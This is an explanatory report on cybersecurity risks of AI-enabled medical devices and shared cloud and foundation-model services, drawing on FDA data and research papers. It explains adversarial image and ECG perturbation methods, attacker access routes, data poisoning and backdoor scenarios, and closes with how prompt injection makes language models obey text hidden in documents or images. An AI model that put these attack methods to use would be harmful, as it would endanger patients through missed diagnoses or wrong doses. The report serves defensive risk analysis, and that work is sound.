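# Security risks of AI-enabled medical devices and shared AI services

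## What AI-enabled medical devices are and how they can be compromised

An AI-enabled medical device is a product, regulated as a medical device, that uses a trained model for part of its medical work. The model may mark a suspected tumour on a scan, detect an irregular heart rhythm, or calculate how much insulin a pump should deliver. Some of these products are only software and run on an ordinary computer; others are part of a machine such as a scanner. Most exchange data with other systems, so an intruder can attack them like any other networked equipment, by stealing data, shutting the device down or altering something inside it. A trained model gives the intruder more to alter, because its behaviour comes from example data and from a very large set of learned numbers, the weights, which engineers cannot read as they would program code. Someone who changes the examples, the weights or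 the incoming image may therefore cause the device to produce a wrong finding while it otherwise seems to work normally.

### What counts as a device, and how many there are

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software with a medical purpose, whether it stands alone or runs inside hardware. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency treats a device as AI-enabled if at least one of its regulated software functions uses AI. This criterion is broad because the agency's draft definition of a model, given in the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers more or less any mathematical construct that makes predictions from new data. Many of these products are also legally "cyber devices" (section 524B), meaning they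 contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats.

Much of the AI used in hospitals is not legally a medical device. Congress excluded software for administration, general wellness and patient records from the definition, along with some decision-support tools whose reasoning a clinician can check independently. A language model that writes visit notes will usually not count as a device, even though a clinician may act on those notes.

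The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized. It had 1,357 entries on 30 September 2025, of which 1,039 were in radiology, as Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies*, reported for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. The update of 4 September 2026 brought it to 1,614, with decisions up to 29 June, according to the consultancy page IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The physician and futurist Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, broke the new total down by specialty:

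| Specialty | Devices, September 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 1,230 | 76.2% |
| Cardiovascular | 154 | 9.5% |
| Neurology | 76 | 4.7% |
| Anesthesiology | 30 | 1.9% |
| Gastroenterology and urology | 27 | 1.7% |
| Hematology | 22 | 1.4% |
| All others | 75 | 4.6% |
| Total | 1,614 | 100% |

The trade publication MedTech Dive notes that the agency sometimes adds older devices to the list, so not all of the 257 extra entries are new products. The list can also miss a device whose public summary never mentions AI, because the agency compiles it from product codes and those summaries. It counts products rather than installations, although the number of hospitals using the software probably matters more for security than the number of entries. The Israeli company Aidoc, for example, held 18 clearances when it announced that its software was running in more than 1,600 hospitals (AuntMinnie,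 *Aidoc secures FDA breakthrough designation for CT triage tool*).

### Two devices, from measurement to treatment

A cloud service could examine CT scans for 100 hospitals and flag the urgent ones. Radiologists typically read emergency scans in order of arrival, so a patient with bleeding in the brain may wait behind routine cases. The service would move that patient's scan to the front. AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system* describes a real product that flags 14 urgent conditions in abdominal scans. For the 11 newest, Aidoc reports that the product flags 97% of true cases on average and correctly leaves 98% of scans without the condition unflagged.

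Now follow one head scan through the imaginary service. Someone could change data or code at each of these points:

1. The scanner measures X-rays and its software computes an image. Whoever controls that software can change the image before anyone has seen it.
2. The scanner sends the image to the hospital's archive with the patient's details attached. An intruder who can write to the archive can alter the picture, or attach it to a different patient.
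3. A gateway program selects the relevant scans and uploads them. A changed setting could hold some scans back, and the service would never receive them.
4. Software in the cloud resizes the image and adjusts its brightness to suit the model. A change here distorts the images from all 100 hospitals.
5. The model turns the image into a score, say 0.83 for bleeding. A different weights file would give a different score.
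6. Ordinary code compares the score with a cut-off and flags the scan if the score is higher. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 would silence this flag and leave the model untouched.
7. The flag travels back to the hospital's worklist, where an intruder could delete it. A radiologist then reads the scan and writes the report on which the patient's doctors act.

Attackers can also target the manufacturer's development of the model, months before the patient arrives. The manufacturer's staff collected old scans, had experts label them, trained the model on most of them and tested it on the rest. They may have started from a model that another company had trained. Chase and colleagues want manufacturers to protect the data at each of these stages, including the test data. An attacker who could alter both the training set and the test set might hide the damage from the manufacturer's own checks.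 Every later update gives attackers the same opportunities.

The second example is an automated insulin pump, a closed-loop device that measures the patient and adjusts treatment without a human decision each time. A sensor under the skin estimates the glucose level every few minutes and sends the reading by radio to a controller. A model in the controller predicts how the level will change, and the pump delivers insulin accordingly. Many pumps on sale use fixed formulas for this, but the pump in this example uses a trained model. Chase and colleagues give dose calculation in an insulin pump as an example of AI that contributes directly to a device's essential performance.

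An intruder could interfere with the sensor reading, the radio link, the model, the software limits on the dose, the command to the pump or the update that the wearer installs. Most of these have a counterpart in the CT service. A radiologist eventually looks at the head scan whatever the service reports, but the pump has no such human check, so a falsely high glucose reading can lead to an unneeded dose of insulin within minutes. Manufacturers and hospitals told Chase and colleagues that they are very careful about giving AI a direct role in treatment, which may be one reason imaging software makes up so much of the FDA list.

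### Where the model runs

The pump runs its model on the device itself, so it can work without a network, and an intruder has to reach each pump separately unless they get into the manufacturer's update system. However, small devices have little power, memory and computing capacity to spare for security. Large machines such as scanners have the capacity, but hospitals keep them for many years, often on outdated software.

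A hospital can also run the model on its own server, which handles the images from all its scanners. The hospital's staff maintain the server, and how well they do so varies by hospital. A break-in affects that hospital's patients.

The CT service's model, by contrast, runs in the manufacturer's cloud. That makes it a shared AI service, meaning a model, or a cloud system running one, on which devices at many hospitals or in many homes depend. The manufacturer now operates part of the device as well as selling it, usually on computers rented from a cloud provider. Chase and colleagues point out that nobody regulates those providers as part of the medical system, and that a manufacturer can test the security of rented systems only within the provider's rules. They also grant that the cloud may be easier to secure, since a large provider looks after the lower layers of software. It is therefore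 hard to say whether a cloud device is easier to break into than a hospital server, but a successful break-in would reach further, because one altered cut-off would apply at all 100 hospitals.

In the last arrangement, the device calls a foundation model, a large general model that other companies adapt or call from their own products. The device sends an image or text, with instructions, to a model that another company runs, and uses the answer to produce its result. The device's manufacturer may not have the model's weights or training data. The company that runs the model may not fully know what is in the training data either. Developers typically cannot know everything in datasets that large, according to an FDA paper on generative AI (AI that produces text or images).

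This dependence can cause a device to fail even without an attacker. The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists what an outside model may influence, including which requests it refuses, how it formats its output and which version is running. If the provider changes any of these, a device that was working may suddenly fail. The FDA raised the matter in a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. It asked how manufacturers should detect changes to a third-party model that could affect safety, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

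This arrangement still seems to be mostly in the future for authorized devices in the United States. Mesko found no generative AI device on the FDA list as of September 2026. The agency has granted "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but does not permit sale, to a patient-facing app from RecovryAI. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announces the same status for software that drafts radiology reports. Foundation models are already on the market in a narrower role. The chest X-ray detector in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) is built on one, and so is Aidoc's CT system. But Aidoc developed its own model, so its hospitals do not depend on an outside model company in the same way.

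### Locked and adaptive models

A locked model stops learning before release. The manufacturer trains and tests it, then ships it as a numbered version, and its weights stay the same until the next version. An adaptive model keeps learning from new data while in use.

Adaptive models can improve faster, but Chase and colleagues see several security risks. Continuous learning may skip the test against a fixed dataset, which might have revealed signs of an attack. It also gives an attacker ongoing opportunities to feed the model false data, and the model may end up learning from its own earlier outputs. A hospital can compare a locked model's weights file with the approved version and treat any difference as suspicious, but an adaptive model's file is supposed to change, so a difference alone doesn't indicate tampering.

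US practice favours locked models. The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and generally expects a new submission for significant changes, unless it has approved the manufacturer's plan for specified changes in advance. About 10% of 2025 clearances included such a plan, according to IntuitionLabs. In September 2026 the agency refused to loosen premarket review for four kinds of radiology AI. *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026) explains that companies therefore cannot push clinically meaningful changes to hospitals as if they were routine cloud updates.

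The term "locked" is less reliable for generative devices because their behaviour depends on the model, the instructions it receives, the documents it looks up and the filters around it. Arnold & Porter list changes to all of these among the FDA's concerns. A manufacturer could leave its own code unchanged and still sell a device that changes whenever the foundation model's owner updates the model.

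### What a security failure does to a patient

Security engineers sort failures by what the owner of a system loses: confidentiality, availability or integrity. For patients the three are very different.

A confidentiality failure exposes private information but does not change the treatment itself. Trained models add some new ways for this to happen. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which reveals a diagnosis if everyone in that dataset had the same disease. In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs features of the training data from the model's outputs. In model theft, an attacker copies the weights file, or sends the model many queries and trains an imitation on the answers. Theft harms the manufacturer first, but it can also affect patients because, as Chase and colleagues note, some attackers probe a model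 to prepare a different attack. An attacker with a private copy can test thousands of altered images without anyone noticing.

An availability attack stops a device or service from working, as ransomware does when it encrypts the files a system needs. If the CT service goes down, radiologists go back to reading scans in order of arrival, and the patient with the brain bleed waits as long as they would have before the service existed. An insulin pump would typically fall back on a preset rate or leave dosing to the wearer. The harm is greater when treatment cannot go ahead without the cloud. Chase and colleagues cite a ransomware attack on the cloud services of Elekta, a radiotherapy equipment maker, that affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities. Staff can at least see that a system is down and start working around it.

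An integrity attack changes data, a model or an output while the device keeps running. For the pump's wearer, this means too much insulin, which can cause confusion, seizures and death, or too little, which is dangerous over a longer period. For the CT patient, it can be worse than an outage, because a busy radiologist reads other people's flagged scans before the one with the bleed and may take the missing flag as mild reassurance. This tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it is called automation bias.

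Such an attack could also go unnoticed for some time. A system that flags 97% of true cases misses three in every hundred even when working normally, so a single missed bleed is not evidence of tampering. Patients' results may not reveal much either. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only three devices whose studies had measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. If nobody has measured how much a device helps patients, a hospital would probably struggle to notice that it had stopped helping.

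Four kinds of integrity attack are specific to trained models:

- An adversarial input is an image, signal or text that someone has altered so that a model gives a wrong answer.
- Data poisoning means putting false or altered examples into the data from which a model learns.
- A backdoor is a hidden rule in a model that produces a chosen wrong output when a trigger appears, such as a small mark in the corner of an image.
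- Prompt injection is text or image content that a language model treats as an instruction, against the intention of whoever runs it.

An attacker may not need any of these methods. Chase and colleagues remind manufacturers that AI has the same coding errors and design flaws as other software. An intruder who logged in to the CT service with a stolen password and raised the cut-off would cause the same missed bleed as one who spent months poisoning the training data.

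## Three views of where the added danger lies

If a stolen password can cause the same missed bleed as a poisoned training set, the AI in a device may not add much danger of its own. Writers on the subject take three views. The new-danger view is that attacks on models add a kind of harm that ordinary device security does not address. The ordinary-security view is that familiar software weaknesses remain the main danger, and that manufacturers and hospitals can extend existing practice to AI. The shared-dependence view is that the main added danger comes from many devices relying on the same model or service. Several writers hold more than one of these views, and a paper for MITRE by Chase and colleagues includes points that support all three.

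### The new-danger view

The medical version of this argument goes back to a policy article published in *Science* in March 2019 by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, most of them at Harvard. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* argued that a very accurate model can still be easy to manipulate with adversarial inputs. An attacker calculates a tiny change to every pixel of an image, so that the changes together push the model towards a wrong answer. Such a pattern has almost no chance of arising by accident, so tests on ordinary patients are unlikely to reveal the weakness. A CT service that flags 97% of true bleeds in a trial might still miss most of the bleeds in scans that an attacker had altered.

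They argued that switching to another type of model would not help, because researchers had found adversarial inputs for essentially every type they had studied, including simple ones such as logistic regression. General-purpose defences existed but made models materially less accurate, so a manufacturer would lose some everyday performance to guard against an attack that might never come. Medicine also makes defence difficult because hospital IT is notoriously hard to update, which delays new defences, and because the true diagnosis is often ambiguous. If experts disagree about whether some moles are cancerous, someone could alter only the photographs of those moles, and a reviewer would have no firm answer to check the model against.

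The attacker in this argument may be an authorized user, whom passwords and firewalls would not keep out. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle, and that the right angle may be enough to change a model's answer. Most of their article concerns billing fraud rather than injury to patients, and they wrote that nobody had yet found such advanced attacks in health care. They also doubted that regulators should hold models back until the models could resist such attacks, since the delay might do more harm than good.

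More recent writers have extended the argument from the image to the model. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital network whose radiology model starts to miss early lung cancers, mostly in certain demographic groups, because an insider has slipped altered images into the training data. The errors look like health disparities that doctors already know about, so nobody suspects an attack. The paper argues that standard validation cannot tell these wrong answers from normal output because the corruption is in the model's learned weights, not in the patient's scan.

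This also makes the fault hard to repair. If an ordinary program gives a wrong dose because a programmer confused two units, an engineer can run it again with the same input, watch each step, find the bad line and correct it. A trained model may give a wrong score even though every line of its code works, because the score comes from a very large number of multiplications and no single one of them is the mistake. Chase and colleagues write that engineers can see that a problem has arisen without understanding how, and cannot be completely confident that a fix will always work. The manufacturer could retrain the model on the images that fooled it, but the next image an attacker prepares might still fool it.

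The case is weaker for some models and some attacks. Chase and colleagues also stress that AI output can vary from one run to the next. That is true of many language models, but a locked image model normally gives the same scan the same score, so its manufacturer can at least reproduce the error. The worry that a patch may not work applies mainly to weaknesses already present in the approved model. If an intruder has swapped the weights file, the hospital can restore the approved one.

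In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why attacks on these devices are harder to detect and stop than attacks on traditional systems: the models are opaque even to their developers, and they depend on data from other companies' equipment. An attacker can break into a glucose meter or a camera and send false readings to the model without tampering with the model itself. Mitra and colleagues consider this the easiest kind of attack to carry out and the hardest to detect. Their argument also partly supports the ordinary-security view, because the attacker gets in through a familiar flaw in a connected device.

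### The ordinary-security view

The MITRE paper's overall conclusion fits this view. Chase and colleagues write that managing the risks of cloud computing and AI "doesn't necessitate an entirely new approach but builds upon existing practices". Manufacturers already draw up threat models, which set out what could go wrong with a device and how to respond, and keep lists of the software components inside it. Chase and colleagues want them to add AI models and cloud services to both. This conclusion about how to organise the work doesn't imply that today's tools are good enough, and the paper describes the new defences for AI as unproven and fast-changing.

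Some security researchers go further and say that attacks on the model itself are mostly a laboratory concern. Probably the best-known statement of this view is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). A gradient is a list showing how much the model's score would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. Researchers make many adversarial inputs by using this list to adjust every pixel in the most harmful direction. Calculating the gradient exactly requires the model's weights. Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom worked at companies such as Meta and Norton, say there is abundant real-world evidence that attackers use simple tactics instead.

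*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that watches networks for intruders. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues to support the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to get past such software. Neither paper is about medicine. Someone who holds the new-danger view could also reply that a successful attack of this kind would leave little evidence.

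In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) discuss an attack in which someone alters a scan so that a model mistakes cancer for healthy tissue, or the reverse. They call the thought horrifying, but point out that accessing the image and altering it undetected takes far more effort than changing the patient's record, which would have the same result. Hospital conditions make their comparison plausible. The security researcher Davy Preuveneers, interviewed by Zorz (2026) in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, says that ward workstations stay logged in for an entire shift because a delay could harm a patient.

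Their reply works better against an intruder than against the dermatologist with the camera, who doesn't need to break into anything. But Finlayson and colleagues also expected cheats to start with simple tricks, such as sending an insurer a photograph of another patient's mole, and to turn to calculated alterations to images only once insurers began checking. The two groups seem to agree that attackers prefer easy methods, but they differ over how soon those methods will stop working.

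Raff and colleagues also offer a calculation of when it makes sense to "harden" a model, meaning to train it to resist adversarial inputs at some cost in accuracy. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of its predictions that are under attack, and *z* the accuracy that hardening would cost. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that attacks on the hardened model have no effect. If an error caused by an attack costs the same as any other error, hardening pays only when

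*z* < *A* × *p*.

Suppose a model that is 95% accurate makes 10,000 predictions, and attackers target 100 of them. If it gets all 100 wrong, plus 5% of the other 9,900, it makes 595 errors. A hardened model that is 94.05% accurate makes the same number. So even when attackers target one prediction in every hundred, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. If they targeted one in a million, almost any loss of accuracy would be too much. The formula also leaves out the expense of training the hardened model, which further weakens the case for it.

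The result depends heavily on the assumption that an error caused by an attack does as much harm as an ordinary one. If it did 100 times as much, the same equations would justify giving up almost 48 points of accuracy in the first example. Raff and colleagues accept that the harm can differ by orders of magnitude, and give the example of a fraudulent loan whose proceeds disappear abroad. For a single patient, the assumption seems about right, since a missed bleed is just as dangerous whether or not someone intended it. But an attacker can choose the patient, or repeat the error until somebody notices. The share of predictions under attack may also be zero for years and then very high for a week, which a long-run average would not show.

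The authors estimated the likelihood of each kind of attack using their own judgement, and for an average company rather than a hospital. They also name situations in which hardening is worth considering, such as after a break-in has exposed the model or its training data, or when customers receive the model and can take it apart. An insulin pump that carries its own model seems to fit the second case. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which draws on a survey of 271 industrial practitioners, reaches a similarly mixed conclusion. It finds that academic research often gives the attacker information that real attackers would rarely have, but that all six of the attacks the paper considers are relevant to AI in actual use.

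### The shared-dependence view

People who hold this view worry more about how many devices an attack can reach than about how the attacker gets in. The attackers who hit Elekta with ransomware needed no special knowledge of AI. Chase and colleagues warn that unregulated cloud providers bring "unknown systemic risks". People who assess the risks do not always account for the effects on hospitals downstream or identify possible choke points, and they may not be asking the right questions. Suppose a hospital buys imaging software from three manufacturers so that it always has an alternative. If all three rent computers from the same provider, or call the same foundation model, the hospital has a choke point that does not appear in any of its contracts.

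The Health Sector Coordinating Council (2026), an advisory body for the US health industry, made a similar argument in April. It said that many critical functions now rely on outside AI vendors, and that traditional risk-management tools do not handle the resulting supply chains well. The council also shares some of the concerns behind the new-danger view, as its June guide treats data poisoning and adversarial attacks as risks specific to AI.

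Abtahi and colleagues combine the two views more closely. In one of their scenarios, someone poisons a medical foundation model at the company that makes it, and the damage reaches between 50 and 200 institutions at once. They give this projection medium confidence and base it partly on the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software.

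Finance researchers have begun to study the same problem. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) models how harm spreads when an attacker compromises an AI vendor that serves many banks. The damage depends on which banks the vendor serves and how they are connected. The same researchers' earlier methods for detecting financial crime all assumed that the models were intact, and the paper examines what happens when that assumption fails at many banks at once. The parallel with hospitals is only partial, since a missed stroke cannot be undone the way a bank payment sometimes can.

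Hospitals can also be vulnerable to the same attack without sharing a service. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks on AI in eye care, cites Finlayson and colleagues' observation that most of the best published methods in medical imaging have the same basic structure. An attack designed for one manufacturer's model may therefore work on another's.

However, sharing a service does not automatically increase the expected damage. Suppose 100 hospitals each run their own server, and an intruder has a 1% chance each year of breaking into any one of them. On average, one hospital a year suffers a break-in, and the chance of at least one break-in is about 63%. If all 100 hospitals move to a single cloud service with the same 1% chance, the average is still one hospital a year, but there is a 99% chance that none is affected and a 1% chance that all 100 are. If the cloud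 provider has better security than the hospitals, which Chase and colleagues think possible, the average falls.

So the number of hospitals alone is not enough to support this view. One possibility is that simultaneous harm is worse than the same harm spread over many years. When every hospital in a region loses the same service, there may be nowhere to send patients and no unaffected hospital to compare results with. Another is that a service used by 100 hospitals attracts more determined attackers, which raises the chance of a break-in above 1%. Both seem likely, but the arithmetic does not establish either.

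### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions of fact:

1. Can attackers change a device's output in practice? Raff and colleagues consider altered inputs a realistic threat but poisoning an unrealistic one for most organisations. Abtahi and colleagues think that an insider with a few hundred altered examples could succeed, however large the training set. The research may not settle this evenly for every type of device, because, according to Chang (2024), in *SoK*, it is highly unbalanced in the medical settings and the attackers it covers.

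2. Would anyone notice? The new-danger view loses much of its force if clinicians reliably catch the errors. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that poisoning would commonly go undetected for 6 to 12 months, but this is expert judgement rather than measurement. It also matters what people would have to notice. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, warns that alterations which change a model's prediction can be difficult for humans to detect. A radiologist who cannot see that someone has altered a scan may still see that the model's answer is wrong.

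3. Can harm follow without a human decision? *Resilient Control Under Side-Channel Compromise for IoMT Devices* is about closed-loop devices, such as pacemakers and automated insulin pumps. Its authors argue that malicious inputs could cause dangerous treatment errors there without triggering the usual network defences.

4. How far does a compromise spread? This depends on how many devices share a service, and also on whether each hospital has its own settings, its own copy of the model or some way to carry on without it. The shared-dependence view is strongest where hospitals have none of these.

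5. Who would attack, and why? The formula from Raff and colleagues turns on how often attacks occur, and nobody has a good figure for that. The writers also have different people in mind. Finlayson and colleagues were thinking mainly of people inside the health system with money at stake, while Abtahi and colleagues concentrate on insiders with routine access to data.

6. Do the protections and rules suffice? Chase and colleagues expect manufacturers to manage by adapting what they already do. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* finds that European guidance covers general IT security but leaves a gap for poisoning and adversarial attacks. Jung and Son (2026), in *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, compared South Korea, the United States and the European Union, and found that the duty to report a safety incident depends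 largely on harm to a patient. A manufacturer that discovered a tampered model before anyone had linked it to an injury might therefore have no duty to report it through that channel.

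## Changing what the model reads: altered scans, signals and hidden instructions

An attacker who wants a wrong finding can change the model's input rather than the model itself. This means altering the numbers in a scan or heart tracing, while for a language model it may only require adding a sentence. Researchers have made both methods work on many models in the laboratory. It is much less clear how an attacker would get altered input into a hospital's device, and whether an attacker with that access would need these methods at all.

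### Why tiny changes add up

A computer stores a grey scan as a list of numbers, one for each pixel, which here run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Call the list *x*. The attacker adds a second list, *d*, and chooses it to make the model's error as large as possible. No pixel may change by more than a small limit, *e*, so that the picture still looks the same to a person:

maximise error(*x* + *d*), where every number in *d* lies between −*e* and +*e*.

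If *e* is 0.02, a pixel can move by about five of the 256 shades of grey in an ordinary digital image.

The solution is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose the attacker wants a higher score. Brightening a pixel helps if its weight is positive, and darkening it helps if its weight is negative. So the attacker changes every pixel by the full 0.02 in whichever direction helps, and all the small effects push the same way. As Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed, the score then moves by

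*e* × average size of a weight × number of pixels.

A small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 pixels. If the model's weights have an average size of 0.01, changing every pixel by 0.02 in the direction that raises the score adds 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2.0, enough to take the score from −1 to +1. Such a model typically turns its score *s* into a probability of disease with the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)), which gives 27% for a score of −1 and 73% for +1. With a cut-off at 50%, the device now reports disease in a healthy patient. An attacker who reversed every change could instead move a sick patient's score from +1 to −1.

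Random noise of the same strength moves the score far less. About half of its changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. In this example, noise would typically move the score by around 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A model can therefore cope well with a noisy scanner and still fail against a pattern no stronger than the noise. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though they allowed a much larger change of 0.25 per pixel.

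The networks in medical devices are not linear, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are still close enough to linear for the method to work, with each pixel's entry in the gradient used in place of its weight. This explanation seems incomplete at best, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behaved less linearly in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The attack works anyway, and the usual version takes small steps to account for the curvature. The attacker computes the gradient, moves every pixel slightly, pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit, and repeats this from the new image.

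### The first medical experiments

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018), a technical forerunner of the 2019 *Science* article, reported the first broad medical test. The researchers built three models, patterned on well-known published ones, to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in skin photographs. They altered the test images in 20 steps, with a limit of 0.02 per pixel. They also tried a visible patch, computed once to work on any image. The table gives the share of images each model still classified correctly.

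| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Tiny changes, attacker has the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tiny changes, attacker has a similar model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Computed patch, attacker has the model | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Computed patch, attacker has a similar model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

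The last row is a control, in which a piece of another picture covered part of the image. This caused some errors, but far fewer than a computed patch of the same size. With full access to the model, the attack never failed, and the models gave their wrong answers with an average confidence of almost 100%. The "similar model" rows describe an easier attack than the label suggests, because the attacker's model had exactly the same design as the target. The researchers also pasted the patches into image files instead of photographing printed ones, so the experiment doesn't show how well a printed patch would work in a clinic.

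Heart tracings needed a different technique because the standard attack left square steps that no heart produces. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), Han, Hu and colleagues used a network design that had won a public competition in 2017. They had 8,528 recordings from single-lead devices, the kind found in smartwatches, and kept a tenth for testing. Two specialists could pick out a tracing altered by the standard attack 95% of the time. When the team instead spread each change smoothly over neighbouring moments, the specialists chose correctly only 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

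The smoothed changes altered the diagnosis for 74% of the tracings that the network had previously read correctly. Specialists who compared 250 pairs of original and altered tracings judged an average of 246.5 pairs to belong to the same class. The researchers deliberately made the network label atrial fibrillation as normal, a dangerous error because this irregular rhythm raises the risk of stroke. For 87.6% of the altered tracings, Han and colleagues could add further random noise and still fool the network, so an attacker would not need to deliver one exact signal. However, the researchers had the model's weights, and they edited stored recordings rather than a live signal from a patient.

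Other researchers obtained similar results. In *ECGadv* (2019), three cardiologists gave altered tracings the same reading as the originals and thought the small irregularities might be instrument noise. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) describes an interfering beat that an attacker can add to any type of heartbeat. It imitated one kind of abnormal beat with up to 65.4% success and another with 56.2%. These rates are probably lower because one fixed pattern had to work on every beat.

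Software can detect some alterations to medical images that people cannot see. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) found that medical image models could be easier to fool than models for everyday photographs. They also found that simple detection programs could distinguish altered medical images from ordinary ones. Given one of each, the better detectors would rank the altered image as more suspicious over 98% of the time.

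### Attacks on newer models

More recent work covers vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 1,000 medical images. The team had no access to the weights of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it computed the alterations on four freely available image models and hoped they would also work on the models being tested. It changed only background areas, by at most about 0.06 per pixel, three times the limit used in 2018, and left the suspected disease untouched. The changes were meant to draw the model's attention away from the diseased area. In one example, a model reported a possible brain tumour in the original scan but described the altered scan as completely normal.

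The main results are hard to translate into risk for patients. Another language model graded the attacks from 0 to 1, with higher scores partly reflecting a close resemblance to the original image. The attack scored 0.67 against an open model, InternVL, and 0.41 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a score of 0.41 doesn't mean that 41% of diagnoses were wrong. The GPT-5 figures are even less reliable, because the text and the results table give conflicting accounts of how well rival attacks did. When Ghosh and colleagues counted wrong classifications of 100 chest X-rays, they fooled one specialised medical model more than 90% of the time. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also reports confident misdiagnoses in a test on 100 chest X-rays.

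So altered images still fool much newer models, even when the attacker has no access to their weights. But the attack on Gemini was weaker than the attacks on open models, and it needed larger changes to the images than the early experiments did. When changes were limited to about 0.016 per pixel, the attack's score against Gemini fell from 0.40 to 0.30.

### What the attacker must know and reach

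These experiments assume that the attacker has some knowledge of the model and a way to change its input, neither of which a hospital would provide. To get the model's weights, an attacker would have to copy the file from a device or hospital server, break into the manufacturer's cloud, or bribe an employee. If the manufacturer built on a freely downloadable model, the attacker can learn something about the weights by downloading that model. To affect a patient, the attacker must also alter the scan before the model receives it, by getting into the scanner, the image archive or the network between them.

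An attacker who can only query the model has to work by trial and error. They could estimate the gradient of a 10,000-pixel image by changing each pixel in turn and seeing how the score moves, though cleverer methods need fewer attempts. They could also train an imitation of the model and hope that an attack on it works on the original. In a hospital, this requires an account on the device, and the result depends on what the device reveals. A CT service that returns a score such as 0.83 is much easier to probe than one that only shows a flag. Thousands of near-identical scans from one hospital would also look odd in the service's logs. A foundation model is more convenient for attackers because they can often open an account with the company that runs it and practise there without going near the hospital, though they eventually still need a way to change a real patient's image.

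Placing an object or text in view requires the least access, because it needs no login. A patient could wear a printed pattern, or the person taking the photograph could add one. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that an eye doctor could fix a computed patch to a camera lens so that the model would classify every image as positive. A security check that compares each image with the original file would not detect the patch, because the original already contains it. This method works mainly on camera images, because printed ink hardly shows up on an X-ray. Attackers can introduce text in more ways, because hospitals routinely receive letters and labelled images from outside.

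Opportunities for attackers to reach a model's input are probably not rare. Mitra and colleagues studied public information on 15 authorized devices and judged that 11 could be fed false data. The weak points included an image server, an endoscope camera and patients' phones. One eye-screening product used a camera that came with a Windows 7 computer. The researchers did not test attacks on the devices, so the study doesn't show that one would succeed on any of the 11. They also cite an FBI notice that about 53% of connected devices in hospitals have known critical vulnerabilities.

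### Hidden instructions

An attacker can use prompt injection without access to the model's gradients or weights. A language model receives its input as one sequence of text, usually the developer's instructions, then the user's question, then any documents, such as a referral letter. The software can mark where each part begins, but those marks are also text in the sequence. The model bases its answer on the whole sequence and has been trained to follow instructions, so if the letter contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it as though the developer had written it.

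A language model can mistake text in its data for instructions. A well-written database program avoids this by keeping commands and data apart, so it treats a patient's surname as a name even if it happens to be a computer command. Developers can train a language model to give some parts of the text more authority than others, which makes it less likely to obey the wrong part but doesn't rule it out. A vision-language model turns a picture into numbers that it processes together with the words, so writing inside the picture can also act as an instruction.

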